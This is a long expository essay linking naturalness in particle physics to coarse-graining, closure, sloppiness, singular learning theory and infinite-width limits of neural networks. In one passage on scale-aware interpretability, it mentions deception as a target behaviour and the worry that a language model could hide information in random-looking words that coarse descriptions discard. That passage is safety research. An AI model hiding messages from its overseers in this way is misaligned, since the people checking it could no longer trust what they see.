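The Higgs boson's measured mass is 125 GeV. With a cut-off of 800 GeV, the shift is about as large as the square of that mass. With a cut-off of 10,000 GeV, the shift is about 160 times larger, and the short-distance value has to cancel all but a small remainder of it. If the Standard Model held up to 10¹⁸ GeV, near the energy at which quantum gravity should become important, the shift and the short-distance value would have to cancel to about thirty digits.

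The cancellation has to be this exact because m² is a relevant parameter, like the difference between a magnet's temperature and its critical temperature. Its ratio to the square of the cut-off grows fourfold each time the cut-off is halved. The boiling point of a liquid also depends on microscopic laws, but is much less sensitive to them. A one per cent stronger attraction between molecules would raise it by roughly one per cent on the absolute scale. With a cut-off of 10¹⁸ GeV, a one per cent change in the short-distance value of m² would change the Higgs mass by a factor of about 10¹⁴.

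Other particles don't have this problem. Victor Weisskopf found in the 1930s that the shift in the electron's mass grows only as the logarithm of the cut-off, while the shift for a particle without spin grows as a power of the cut-off (Williams 2018, *Two Notions of Naturalness*). Wilson later explained that the electron's shift grows so slowly because a massless electron would have an additional symmetry, so every correction to its mass must be proportional to the mass itself. Even with a cut-off of 10¹⁸ GeV, the correction from electromagnetism is only about a sixth of the electron's mass. Wilson added that nature seemed to contain no weakly interacting particles without spin, but experimenters found one, the Higgs boson, in 2012.

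Physicists call a theory natural if its low-energy quantities don't depend delicately on physics at the cut-off. Some instead call a theory natural if its constants are probable under some distribution of possible values. Williams argues that effective field theory supports only the first definition. The second needs a probability distribution over possible theories, which no experiment has supplied.

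### Weaker and stronger autonomy

Branahl's paper distinguishes weak from strong autonomy in low-energy theories. Weak autonomy means that once a theory's constants have been measured, physics far outside its range doesn't disturb its predictions. Strong autonomy means that the constants themselves are insensitive to high-energy values. The Standard Model has weak autonomy at the energies tested so far, because physicists can insert the measured Higgs mass and calculate, but it lacks strong autonomy if its cut-off is very high. Branahl quotes Williams as saying that theories with only weak autonomy violate "the spirit, though not the letter" of effective field theory.

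Cao and Schweber based their layers on the decoupling theorem, but the theorem allows heavy particles to shift the constants by any amount. Dijkstra (2018), in *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics*, therefore argues that the theorem can't support their picture unless the constants are also natural. This objection matters if the layers are meant to let physicists estimate the constants before measuring them, which requires strong autonomy. Predictions that use measured constants require only weak autonomy.

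Strong autonomy had some successes before the Higgs boson. The electric energy of a point-like electron is infinite in classical physics, and antimatter removes most of the problem. The mass difference between charged and neutral pions is natural only if new physics appears by about 0.8 GeV, and the rho meson has nearly that mass. The most impressive case involved two kinds of kaon with almost equal masses. The difference could be so small without a delicate cancellation only if something new appeared below about 3 GeV. Theorists used this to estimate the mass of the charm quark, and experimenters then found the quark in that range.

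The same reasoning suggested that something new should appear not far above 800 GeV to limit the shift in the Higgs mass. The favourite candidate was supersymmetry, which gives each known particle a partner with a different spin. The two particles' contributions to the shift largely cancel at energies above the partner's mass. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to produce such partners. Williams reported that its first two runs had not found them, and Branahl wrote in 2024 that experiments had excluded the crucial versions of supersymmetry.

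This result doesn't refute strong autonomy outright, because naturalness is a matter of degree. If new particles limit the shift at 3,000 GeV, the numbers have to cancel to about one part in 15, which could be an accident. At 10,000 GeV, they would have to cancel to about one part in 160. But physicists can no longer assume that a constant is insensitive to microscopic physics just because the theory containing it works. The cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of the universe, is another reason for caution, because estimates of the quantum contribution to it exceed the observed value by a factor of up to 10¹²⁰.

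Physicists disagree about what to do next. Gian Giudice, a theorist at CERN, holds that the puzzle remains, just as a patient is still ill when the doctor can't find a diagnosis. Sabine Hossenfelder regards 125 GeV as simply a constant of nature and would abandon the principle. Rosaler and Harlander (2018), in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*, give a reason to think the cancellation isn't physical. The same theory can be written with many different cut-offs, each with its own short-distance constants, and all versions give the same predictions. The atoms in a magnet sit on a real grid, so the constants at that spacing have a special status, but no one has found such a grid in particle physics. The huge cancellation may therefore only reflect an awkward choice of cut-off.

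That argument works against the cancellation in the formula, but Rosaler and Harlander set aside the version of naturalness that concerns sensitivity between scales, which is harder to dismiss. If a real particle of mass M, far above the collider's range, interacts with the Higgs boson, then the Higgs mass depends on M² whatever the cut-off. The puzzle therefore depends partly on whether such particles exist.

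Branahl concludes more boldly that the sensitivity is a sign that the Higgs boson is fundamental and will appear in any future theory. There is reason to doubt this. A fluid near its critical point also has a correlation length that is far larger than its molecules and extremely sensitive to a relevant parameter, but nobody concludes that the fluid's density is fundamental.

### Does universality explain more than separate derivations?

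Philosophers also disagree about what the renormalization group explains. With enough computing power, someone could in principle calculate the exponent ν for water, xenon and a uniaxial magnet, each from its own molecules or atoms, and get 0.63 for all three. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that these separate calculations would explain each substance's value but make their agreement look like a coincidence. The renormalization group shows that the agreement is not a coincidence, because the differences between the substances shrink under coarse-graining.

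Critics answer that this is still a derivation from microscopic models, carried out for many of them at once, so it gives no reason to deny that the parts explain the whole. They are right about that, but a general derivation can also show where a result might fail. The central limit theorem, for instance, assumes finite variance, a condition that a list of distributions approaching the normal curve would not reveal.

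Unlike a list of known substances, the general derivation also covers new ones, provided that they belong to the space of models on which the flow acts. Physicists have good evidence that a new simple fluid would belong to this space, because they have measured many other fluids. They have no comparable evidence for physics near the Planck length.

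## What could play the part of scale in a trained network?

Physicists coarse-grain a fluid or a magnet by averaging over neighbours, because neighbouring parts act on one another most strongly. There is no equally obvious way to coarse-grain a trained network. In the simplest kind of network, every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, so no two units in a layer are closer together than any other two. The weights aren't measured in lengths or energies either. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for scale: the number of units, the depth, the strength of the patterns in the data, the training time, and the level of detail of the features the network has learned.

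A substitute for scale would ideally have a wide gap between the microscopic and the macroscopic, like the eleven powers of ten in length between a water molecule and a 10-metre wave. With or without such a gap, it must pass a test called closure, which requires that the present macroscopic quantities be enough to predict future ones, so that also knowing the microscopic state would not improve the prediction.

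### Closure in a system with three states

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Here is one with three states:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Suppose we merge A and B into a group, G. The chance of moving to C is 0.2 from either state, so we can forget which of the two the system is in. The merged chain moves from G to C with probability 0.2 and from C to G with probability 0.4. If it starts in G, its chance of being in C is 0.2 after one step and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 after two. We couldn't merge A and C, because they move to B with different probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1. In general, we may merge two states only if they have equal probabilities of moving to every other group.

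Now suppose that B moves to C with probability 0.5 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. An observer who sees only G can't tell whether the chance of moving to C is 0.2 or 0.5. The system's history helps a little. If the system has just arrived from C, it is in A three times out of four, and its chance of moving back to C is 0.275. If it then stays in G for another step, the chance rises to 0.33.

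Over a long record, the system moves from G to C in about 33 per cent of the steps that begin in G. A forecast based on that average would be right in the long run but wrong for both A and B, and it would fail if someone deliberately put the system in B. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that a rule that works on historical frequencies is weaker than closure for every starting state. A network's average test results have the same weakness if they combine cases that behave differently.

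### Closed levels without a gap

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare closed levels to software, which follows its own rules whatever the electrons in the computer are doing. They call a macroscopic level causally closed if every microscopic difference that matters for its future is also visible at the macroscopic level. Someone could then control the level without attending to the microscopic details, provided the microscopic description leaves nothing out. They proved that causal closure is equivalent to the condition on prediction.

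One of their examples is a gas of 40 molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, we pick a molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, its count falls by one with probability qz/40, whichever molecules they are. The count is therefore closed, and its 41 possible values replace about a trillion arrangements. This would work equally well with four molecules, because the closure comes from a symmetry, the interchangeability of the molecules, rather than from a gap between scales. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) makes the general point that a suitable symmetry of the dynamics is enough to produce a closed level.

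Another example is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose units switch one another on and off. Its weights come from a formula that adds up the patterns it is meant to store, so the total signal reaching each unit depends only on how closely the present state matches each pattern. For a network with 1,000 units and ten patterns, we can therefore predict how these ten matches will change from their present values alone, as well as we could from the full state. We know to use the matches because the network's designer wrote the patterns into the weights, but nobody knows in advance which quantities to use in a network trained by adjusting its weights step by step.

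Useless quantities can also pass the test. A macroscopic variable that never changes is closed, and so is pure noise. The chosen level therefore has to include the behaviour we want to predict. Rosas and colleagues add that their method is hard to apply to data from large systems, because it requires estimating a model of how histories lead to different futures.

### Closure during training

For a network in training, we might hope to predict future outputs from present ones. A network with two weights, a and w, whose output u is their product, shows why this can fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, set its desired output to 2. Training then changes the output at the rate

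(a² + w²) × (2 − u)

The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but the rates are 2 and 4.25, so the output alone is not closed. Adding a² + w² as a second macroscopic quantity restores closure, but this replaces two weights with two quantities, so the description is no simpler.

Larger networks can do better. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 240 hidden units and 720 weights on three inputs. Each unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum, and they grouped the units by which inputs activated them. Using five averages for each of three groups, 15 numbers in all, they predicted the network's outputs on those inputs with an error of about 10⁻¹³. The equations for these averages hold only while no unit switches on or off for any of the inputs, and the test covered a short stretch of training in which none did.

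The 15 numbers don't determine what the network would do with a fourth input. An exact and smooth macroscopic description that reproduced the network's output for every possible input would need at least 480 variables, two-thirds of the number of weights, for the weight settings that Wang and colleagues analysed. How far we can compress a network depends on which of its outputs we want to predict.

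### Five candidates for scale

With the number of units as the scale, the contributions of individual units would average out. The gap is between one unit and the whole layer, and developers can widen it by adding units. Wang and colleagues measured the effect in networks with 60 to 1,920 hidden units. The variation in output between random starting points shrank as one over the square root of the width, so a layer 32 times wider had about 5.7 times less variation. They again used only three inputs. (Whether such averaging survives in realistic training is the subject of the theory of very wide networks.)

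Depth looks like a natural candidate because each layer transforms the output of the one before, much as each round of coarse-graining acts on the result of the last. In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab constructed an exact mapping between one coarse-graining scheme and a type of network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. But later work suggested that such networks don't always pick out the large-scale features physicists want, according to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026).

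Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, tested depth in small six-block networks that filled in missing symbols in artificial sequences. They varied how far correlations extended along a sequence and compared networks with and without attention, the component that lets a network combine information from different positions. When correlations faded over about one symbol, attention was irrelevant in the physicist's sense, and both kinds of network reached the same loss. The network without attention averaged away the differences between positions, and its internal signals collapsed to roughly two effective dimensions. When correlations extended over about seven symbols, attention became relevant and lowered the loss. So what the layers could discard depended on the data as well as the architecture.

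These experiments show changes from layer to layer, but six steps leave little room for a wide gap between scales. The analogy is also loose, because physicists apply the same coarse-graining rule repeatedly, while the layers of an ordinary network have different weights. Haggi-Mani and Rish don't claim universality, which would require different trained networks to share a fixed point.

If we rank patterns in the data by strength, we would average away the weak ones. Greenspan and colleagues report sharp drops in some of these rankings, and such a drop would be a gap between the patterns we keep and those we average away. Where strengths instead follow a power law, as in some theories of neural scaling laws, there is no such gap, so the choice of cut-off depends on how much accuracy we want.

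Training time can separate strong patterns from weak ones, because networks that start with very small weights tend to learn the strong ones first. The two-weight network shows how large the separation is. If its desired output is s and its weights start equal, the output grows at the rate 2u(s − u). Starting from one millionth, it reaches half of s after a time of about

ln(1,000,000 × s) / 2s

which is 0.8 for s = 10 and 6.9 for s = 1. In between, we could treat the strong pattern as settled and the weak one as absent. But starting from a value a thousand times smaller would add only about 3.5 to the later time, and patterns of similar strength would overlap. Greenspan and colleagues caution that this picture of separate stages applies best to early training and simple tasks.

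The level of detail of learned features is the hardest candidate to define. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With a longer list, a feature for "scientist" may split into separate features for Einstein and Turing. Coarse-graining would merge them again. But nobody has shown that the splitting stops at a natural level. Autoencoders trained on different data or in different runs can also produce different features, so the scale may depend partly on the autoencoder and not only on the network being studied.

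### Prediction from a few combinations of parameters

A model can also be predictable without any gap. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes coarse-graining, which compresses a system's states, from parameter compression, in which only a few combinations of parameters affect the behaviour we observe.

Take a mixture of two radioactive substances that decay at rates of 1 and 1.1. If we measure only their total activity,

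e^(−t) + e^(−1.1t)

it is 0.701 after one unit of time. Raising both rates by 0.05 lowers this by 0.034. Raising the first by 0.05 and lowering the second by the same amount changes it by only 0.0009. The sum of the rates is a stiff combination of parameters, one that strongly affects the prediction, and their difference is a sloppy one. We can predict the total well while knowing almost nothing about the difference.

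Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this with the Fisher information matrix, g. If the parameters change by small amounts δθ, the squared distance between the old and new predictions is

ds² = Σ g_ij δθ_i δθ_j

where the distance says how easily data could tell the two apart. Each eigenvector of g is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue says how strongly the predictions depend on it. In many models, the eigenvalues form a roughly geometric series. If one eigenvalue is ten billion times smaller than another, measuring its combination takes ten billion times as much data, and a change in that combination has a hundred thousand times less effect.

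Machta and colleagues used a model of particles hopping along a line to connect this to ordinary coarse-graining. Seven parameters gave the probabilities of staying put or moving up to three places either way. After one hop, all seven were equally easy to measure. After several hops, the particles' positions depended mainly on the rate at which particles appeared, their average drift, and how fast they spread. The other details of the hops mattered less, as the higher cumulants do in the central limit theorem. In an Ising model with 13 parameters, two combinations of parameters remained important after coarse-graining, and these measure the temperature and the magnetic field.

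Sloppiness in these two cases comes from a ratio of scales. The same kind of hierarchy appears in models from biology and in a neural network, where nobody has identified such a ratio. Each parameter combination matters less than the last by a broadly similar factor, so there is usually no clear cutoff between those to keep and those to drop. How many to keep depends on the accuracy we need, as in an effective field theory.

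But the hierarchy depends on what we measure. If we could track each radioactive substance separately, both rates would matter. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) explains that there is no natural way to measure distance between parameter settings until we choose what to observe. To call a combination of a network's weights sloppy, we have to say which outputs we have checked.

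Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared networks by their predictions instead of their weights. They trained 2,296 network configurations, which differed in architecture, size, training method and random seed, to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models. They treated each model's predictions on all the photographs as a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, then looked for a few dimensions that would reproduce the distances between the points.

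Three dimensions accounted for 76 per cent of the structure in these distances, and 50 accounted for 98 per cent. A smaller experiment on the ImageNet photographs gave 84 per cent for three dimensions and 96 per cent for 50. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths, but the training method made little difference. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

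Some agreement is unsurprising, since most of the networks ended up with nearly perfect answers on the photographs used for this comparison. But the paths also curved away from the most direct route to the right answers in similar ways, which the shared endpoint can't explain. Networks that began somewhere very different, after training on random labels, soon joined the same path. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses simpler linear networks, which can be solved mathematically, to argue that the similarity comes from the task, not from a lack of flexibility in the networks.

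Even so, the result is weaker than closure, because Mao and colleagues' measurement doesn't show that the few coordinates describing where the networks have been are enough to predict where training goes next. Their distance is an average over photographs, so it would barely change if a behaviour appeared in only one photograph out of 50,000. On new photographs, the typical error ranged from about 10 per cent for a large residual network to 40 per cent for a fully connected one.

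### Weight changes that leave the function unchanged

Sloppy changes to the weights have little effect on the output. Other changes, such as swapping two units or moving along the curve aw = 1 in the two-weight network, have no effect. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes how this degeneracy, where different weights give the same output, affects learning.

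The theory asks what volume of weight settings has a loss within ε of the minimum. In an ordinary model with d weights, the loss rises as the square of the distance from a single best setting. Each weight then has room to vary by about √ε, and the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2). For a degenerate model it shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

volume ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. In the two-weight network, the good settings form a narrow strip along a curve, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the volume tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The tolerance ε acts as a resolution, and 2λ is the effective number of weights at fine resolution, here one instead of two.

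A Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings by how well they explain the data, prefers regions where

n × loss + λ ln n

is small, with n the number of examples. Suppose two regions have λ = 5 and λ = 50. With a million examples, the learner prefers the simpler region unless its loss is higher by more than about 0.0006 per example. With more data, the allowance shrinks, and the learner can move to the more complex region. This would explain why learning can proceed in stages. Greenspan and colleagues cite work by Jesse Hoogland and others that found signs of such stages early in the training of networks that predict text, and interpreted them by analogy with Watanabe's theory.

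The analogy has limits. Ordinary training follows a single path through the weights instead of weighing every setting, so it need not tend toward the same settings. Further training can also change two settings at different speeds even when they compute the same function, as (1, 1) and (2, ½) do. A degenerate direction can therefore still matter for predicting what the network will learn next, even though it doesn't affect the current outputs.

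### A bound on the discarded details

Greenspan and colleagues want to use coarse-graining to check whether AI systems are safe. Under their agenda, scale-aware interpretability, researchers would describe a network by a reduced set of features and then bound the effect of everything left out. They hope to show that changing only the discarded features could not alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. If the behaviour were deception, for example, a small enough bound would mean that the discarded features could not produce it.

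Present methods usually judge a simplified description by how well it reproduces the network on average, which is easier than guaranteeing a limit on its error. Suppose a description discards 10,000 features, each of which can shift some output by 0.001. The shifts typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 10 if they all point the same way. Averages measure the random case, but training or an adversary might make the shifts align. Greenspan and colleagues worry, among other things, that a language model could hide information in words that look random, which a coarse description would discard.

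They have not yet demonstrated such a bound. Their paper is a proposal, and its two main products, a toy network with a known hierarchy of features and a general tool for extracting features at an adjustable level of detail, are left for later. They cite more modest results. In one, researchers simplified a toy autoencoder by removing the parameter directions with little Fisher information. In another, a classifier could still recognise images of handwritten digits generated from only a few low-order correlations. Both suggest that much detail can be discarded for a particular purpose, but neither bounds the largest effect that the discarded detail could have.

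Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that a network's natural scales may be hard to find, that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in real systems, and that the computations may require too much computing power for the largest models. They also warn that a feature could be dangerously irrelevant, like the fading term in the five-dimensional magnet, so showing that it shrinks under coarse-graining would not be enough for a guarantee.

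### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the information about a system that matters far away usually fits in a summary much shorter than a full description of the system, and that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will learn much the same summaries. In a typical example of his, the temperature and pressure of a gas matter to distant objects, but the positions of its molecules don't. If he is right, researchers might find familiar concepts inside networks with very different designs.

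Part of the case that few quantities matter at a distance is mathematical. When information passes through a long series of steps, each of which can lose some, only what every step preserves survives indefinitely. In the first three-state chain above, the effect of starting in G or C on the chance of later being in C is multiplied by 0.4 at each step, so after ten steps it is about one ten-thousandth of its original size. If the chain consisted of two regions with no way between them, the starting region would matter forever. This argument does not support the further claim that different learners will represent the surviving quantities in the same way.

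The evidence for that second claim is mixed. *Invariance before structure* links parameter compression to the finding that networks with different starting weights and architectures develop similar internal representations. The hypothesis would also predict Mao and colleagues' shared path, but that path concerns predictions, which could agree even if the concepts behind them differed. However, sparse autoencoders can extract different features from similar data, so either the networks lack a unique set of concepts or the autoencoders fail to find it.

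The hypothesis also needs a definition of "far away". In a gas it means far away in space, but in a network it could mean later layers, later words in a text or later stages of training. A summary that is enough for one of these may not be enough for the others.

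## Do individual weights stop mattering in very wide networks?

Width has the most developed theory of the candidates for scale in a network. Researchers can work out what a network would learn if the number of units in a layer grew without limit, and estimate how far a real network departs from this. The result depends on the number they choose to divide the network's output by.

### A sum of many random terms

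Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Here wᵢ·x is the weighted sum that unit i receives, φ is the rule that turns this sum into a signal, and aᵢ is the weight from the unit to the output. Before training, the computer draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. For a given input, the n terms are therefore independent random numbers, and dividing by √n keeps the spread of their sum the same at every width. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of outputs over many random seeds approaches a normal distribution as n grows. This distribution is symmetric because each aᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative. Its first departure from the normal curve is therefore in the fourth cumulant, and it shrinks as 1/n.

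Now suppose we train the network on one example x with desired output y, in small steps that reduce the squared error. Each step changes the output for any other input x′ in proportion to

K(x′, x) × (y − f(x))

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much learning about x changes the answer to x′. To calculate it, we multiply the slopes of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to each weight, then add up the products. Each slope contains a factor of 1/√n, so K is an average over the n units. Its variation between seeds shrinks as 1/√n, and at infinite width every seed has the same K.

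The initial output does not settle down in this way. It is a sum divided by √n instead of n, so it varies between seeds by the same amount at every width, and training removes only part of this variation. If K stays constant during training, as it does in this limit, the final answer to x′ is

f₀(x′) + [K(x′, x) / K(x, x)] × (y − f₀(x))

where f₀ is the output before training. Suppose the ratio of the two kernels is 0.6 and the desired output is 2. A seed with f₀(x) = 0.5 and f₀(x′) = −0.3 ends with an answer of 0.6, while a seed with f₀(x) = −0.5 and f₀(x′) = 0.4 ends with 1.9. Both networks are infinitely wide and both fit the training example perfectly, but they disagree about the new input. Only the distribution of answers over seeds is predictable. It is a normal distribution, and theorists can calculate its mean and spread.

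### Two ways to become infinitely wide

K stays constant because the weights hardly move. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is of order 1/√n, so training moves each weight by only about 1/√n. This is too little to change what a unit responds to, but n such changes, all in helpful directions, are enough to correct the output. Theorists call this the lazy limit. The units' responses to each input, called features, keep their random initial values, and the output depends linearly on the changes in the weights.

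We can also take the limit by dividing the output by n instead of √n and making the training steps n times larger to compensate. In this limit, called the feature-learning limit, each weight moves by an amount that doesn't shrink with width.

We can compare the lazy and feature-learning versions exactly in a network made of n copies of the earlier two-weight network, each contributing aᵢwᵢ to the output f. The desired output is again 2. The kernel K is the average of aᵢ² + wᵢ², which starts at about 2. During training, K² − 4f²/n stays constant in the lazy version, and K² − 4f² stays constant in the feature-learning version. If the output starts at zero, the kernel of a lazy network with a thousand units rises only from 2 to 2.004, while the kernel of a feature-learning network rises to 4.47 at any width.

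This example also passes the test of closure, and with a thousand units the two quantities f and K replace 2,000 weights. Realistic networks are not so simple. In the feature-learning limit, we generally have to follow the whole distribution of weights across the units. Each unit adjusts to the network's errors, which depend only on the average over all units. Weiss's theory of magnets treats atoms in the same way, and theorists call both approaches mean-field theory. In a magnet it is an approximation, because each atom interacts mainly with its neighbours. In this network every unit affects every other through the shared output, so for a fixed amount of training the approximation becomes exact as the layer widens.

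The average over infinitely many units has no random part, so the distribution of weights evolves deterministically. The initial output also shrinks to zero, as 1/√n, so networks trained from different random seeds end up with the same function. In the terms used for water, the outcome in this limit is robust to state, whereas in the lazy limit only the distribution of outcomes is.

Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, argued that both limits had considerable shortcomings as models of finite networks. In particular, he found no useful mean-field limit for plain gradient descent with more than two hidden layers. Greg Yang and Edward Hu then published the maximal update parameterization (µP), a set of scaling rules that preserve feature learning at any depth.

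In deep networks under µP, small changes to individual weights together have a large effect on the signal, which *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (2022) proves for networks whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. A weight in a middle layer starts with a size of about 1/√n and moves by only about 1/n. With n = 10,000 units, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, so a typical weight changes by one per cent. The starting weights have random signs and largely cancel, so 10,000 of them contribute only about 1 to the next unit's signal. The changes line up instead of cancelling, so together they also contribute about 1, as much as the starting weights.

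### What the lazy limit leaves out

The kernel determines which inputs the network treats as similar. In the lazy limit, the architecture and the distribution of the initial random weights fix the kernel before training. A lazy network trained on photographs of animals can only combine the random features it started with, so it can't learn to respond more to ears and less to the background.

As a result, lazy theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Roberts and Yaida also point out that the details of the learning algorithm don't affect the trained lazy network, but they do affect real networks with more than one layer.

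Real networks can be lazy or not, depending on how they start. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three. With a small output multiplier, its units grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. The paper also cites evidence that language models are nearly lazy during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. The lazy limit may therefore be more useful for predicting small adjustments to a model than for explaining how it acquired its abilities.

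### Depth divided by width

Roberts and Yaida, working with Boris Hanin, start from the lazy limit and add corrections for finite width, much as physicists add terms to an effective field theory:

distribution of trained networks = infinite-width result + (first correction)/n + (second correction)/n² + …

The first correction already restores feature learning and the influence of the learning algorithm. Each layer adds its own correction, so the total size depends on depth as well as width, and the small parameter is the depth L divided by the width n.

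A linear network before training illustrates this. Suppose the weights are scaled so that the average squared signal stays the same from layer to layer. In an infinitely wide layer, the squared signals of two units vary independently from seed to seed. At finite width they tend to be large or small together. Their covariance in layer ℓ, relative to the square of the average, is

(1 + 2/n)^(ℓ−1) − 1 ≈ 2(ℓ − 1)/n

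The table compares the exact value with the first correction for layers of 1,000 units.

| Layer | Exact value | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

The approximation is excellent at ten layers but useless when the network is as deep as it is wide. The average signal strength across a layer also varies more between seeds as depth grows, by about 14 per cent in the tenth layer and by about two and a half times its average in the thousandth. A network this deep can't be trained reliably, because the signal explodes with some seeds and fades away with others.

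The order of the limits therefore matters. The outputs follow a normal distribution if the width goes to infinity first, but become chaotic if the depth does. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes infinite width as generically an unstable fixed point. In this example, a small departure from it grows from layer to layer, as a relevant parameter does in a magnet.

Roberts and Yaida work mainly with multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, though they see no technical obstacle to extending the method. Current language models also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. These connections let a network be deeper before the expansion fails. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves that the limits of infinite width and infinite depth can be taken in either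 order when training linear residual networks. The right limit for practical networks is less clear. Developers can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, these two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions.

### Learning rates that carry over to wider networks

The best-known practical use of this theory is choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Training is slow if the rate is too small and unstable if it is too large. Trying many values on the largest models would take too much compute. Under the usual scaling rules the best value changes with width, but under µP it stays nearly constant, so developers can find it on a narrow model and use it on a wide one.

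Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, however steep the slope. A hidden unit adds up n weighted inputs, so if the weight changes all push its signal in the same direction, one step alters the signal by about n times the learning rate. The learning rate for hidden layers must therefore shrink as 1/n to keep this change from growing with n. The embedding layer, which turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, looks up a stored list instead of adding up n inputs, so its learning rate can stay the same.

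In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested which of µP's rules matter in language models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. µP differs from their version of the standard rules in four ways, and they trained models with all 16 combinations of these differences. Nearly all of the benefit came from µP's higher learning rate in the embedding layer. Adding only that change to the standard rules made learning rates transfer about as well as under µP, and removing it from µP made training unstable.

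They also note that the derivation of µP assumes conditions that real training violates. It assumes that the number of training steps and the amount of data stay fixed as the width goes to infinity, but developers train for many more steps than a layer has units and use more data for larger models. It also assumes that the changes in the weights line up fully with the signals they act on, which they don't. Counting terms did identify the setting that matters, but successful transfer is only weak evidence that real networks follow the infinite-width limit.

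Mathematicians have proved part of the result. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best learning rate converges as width grows in deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that the best rate could still converge too slowly for small models to be a good guide, and treats longer training as a major difficulty. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports research in which transfer under µP worked mainly early in training. To make it last, developers had to adjust weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights.

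Transfer can also fail abruptly. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) describes a two-layer network whose best learning rate settled towards about 0.1 as the width grew, then jumped at a width of 8,192. Results from the narrower networks would have given little warning of this. The researchers suggest that the two layers need different rates, and that beyond a certain width the second contributes more to lowering the loss. When they divided the second layer's rate by 50, each width had roughly a single best learning rate, and the loss was lower than before.

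### Networks of different widths compared directly

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested the feature-learning limit more directly in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They trained networks of many widths under µP and compared their losses, their outputs on individual test inputs and their internal signals. They used the widest network as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one, which nobody can train.

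The width at which networks began to agree depended on the task. For sorting five million small images into classes, 128 channels per layer (the measure of width for image networks) were enough for agreement throughout training. On the harder ImageNet photographs, networks came close to agreement at about 512 channels over four passes through the data. For predicting text from Wikipedia, they needed a width of about 4,000 to agree over one pass. These widths are realistic, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a width of 12,288. The networks also agreed in their answers to individual test inputs, which is stronger evidence than equal average losses.

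On the two harder tasks, the networks agreed early in training and then diverged, the narrowest first. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. One is random variation between seeds, which shrinks as 1/n and can be removed by averaging the outputs of many networks. The other, which they call the bias of narrower width, remains after averaging. In narrow networks this bias was much larger than the random variation, and a single wide network did better than an average of many narrow ones. In a simple model, they traced the bias to the narrow network's kernel, which places more of the task in patterns that take longer to learn.

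In these results, the differences in loss between seeds were too small to see on the graphs, even where differences between widths were obvious. The particular weights therefore stopped mattering for the average loss well before the width did. They may still matter for rare inputs, and a single weight may still have a large effect, as some do in large language models.

The drift is also a problem for expansions in 1/n. Late in training on ImageNet and on text, the gap between the loss and its wide limit shrank as an inverse power of the width, but the exponent depended on the task and was clearly different from one. The standard corrections to the mean-field limit predict an exponent of exactly one for every task. The networks seem to approach a limit, but theorists can't yet calculate how far a given network is from it, whereas they can calculate the error in Fermi's theory of weak decay.

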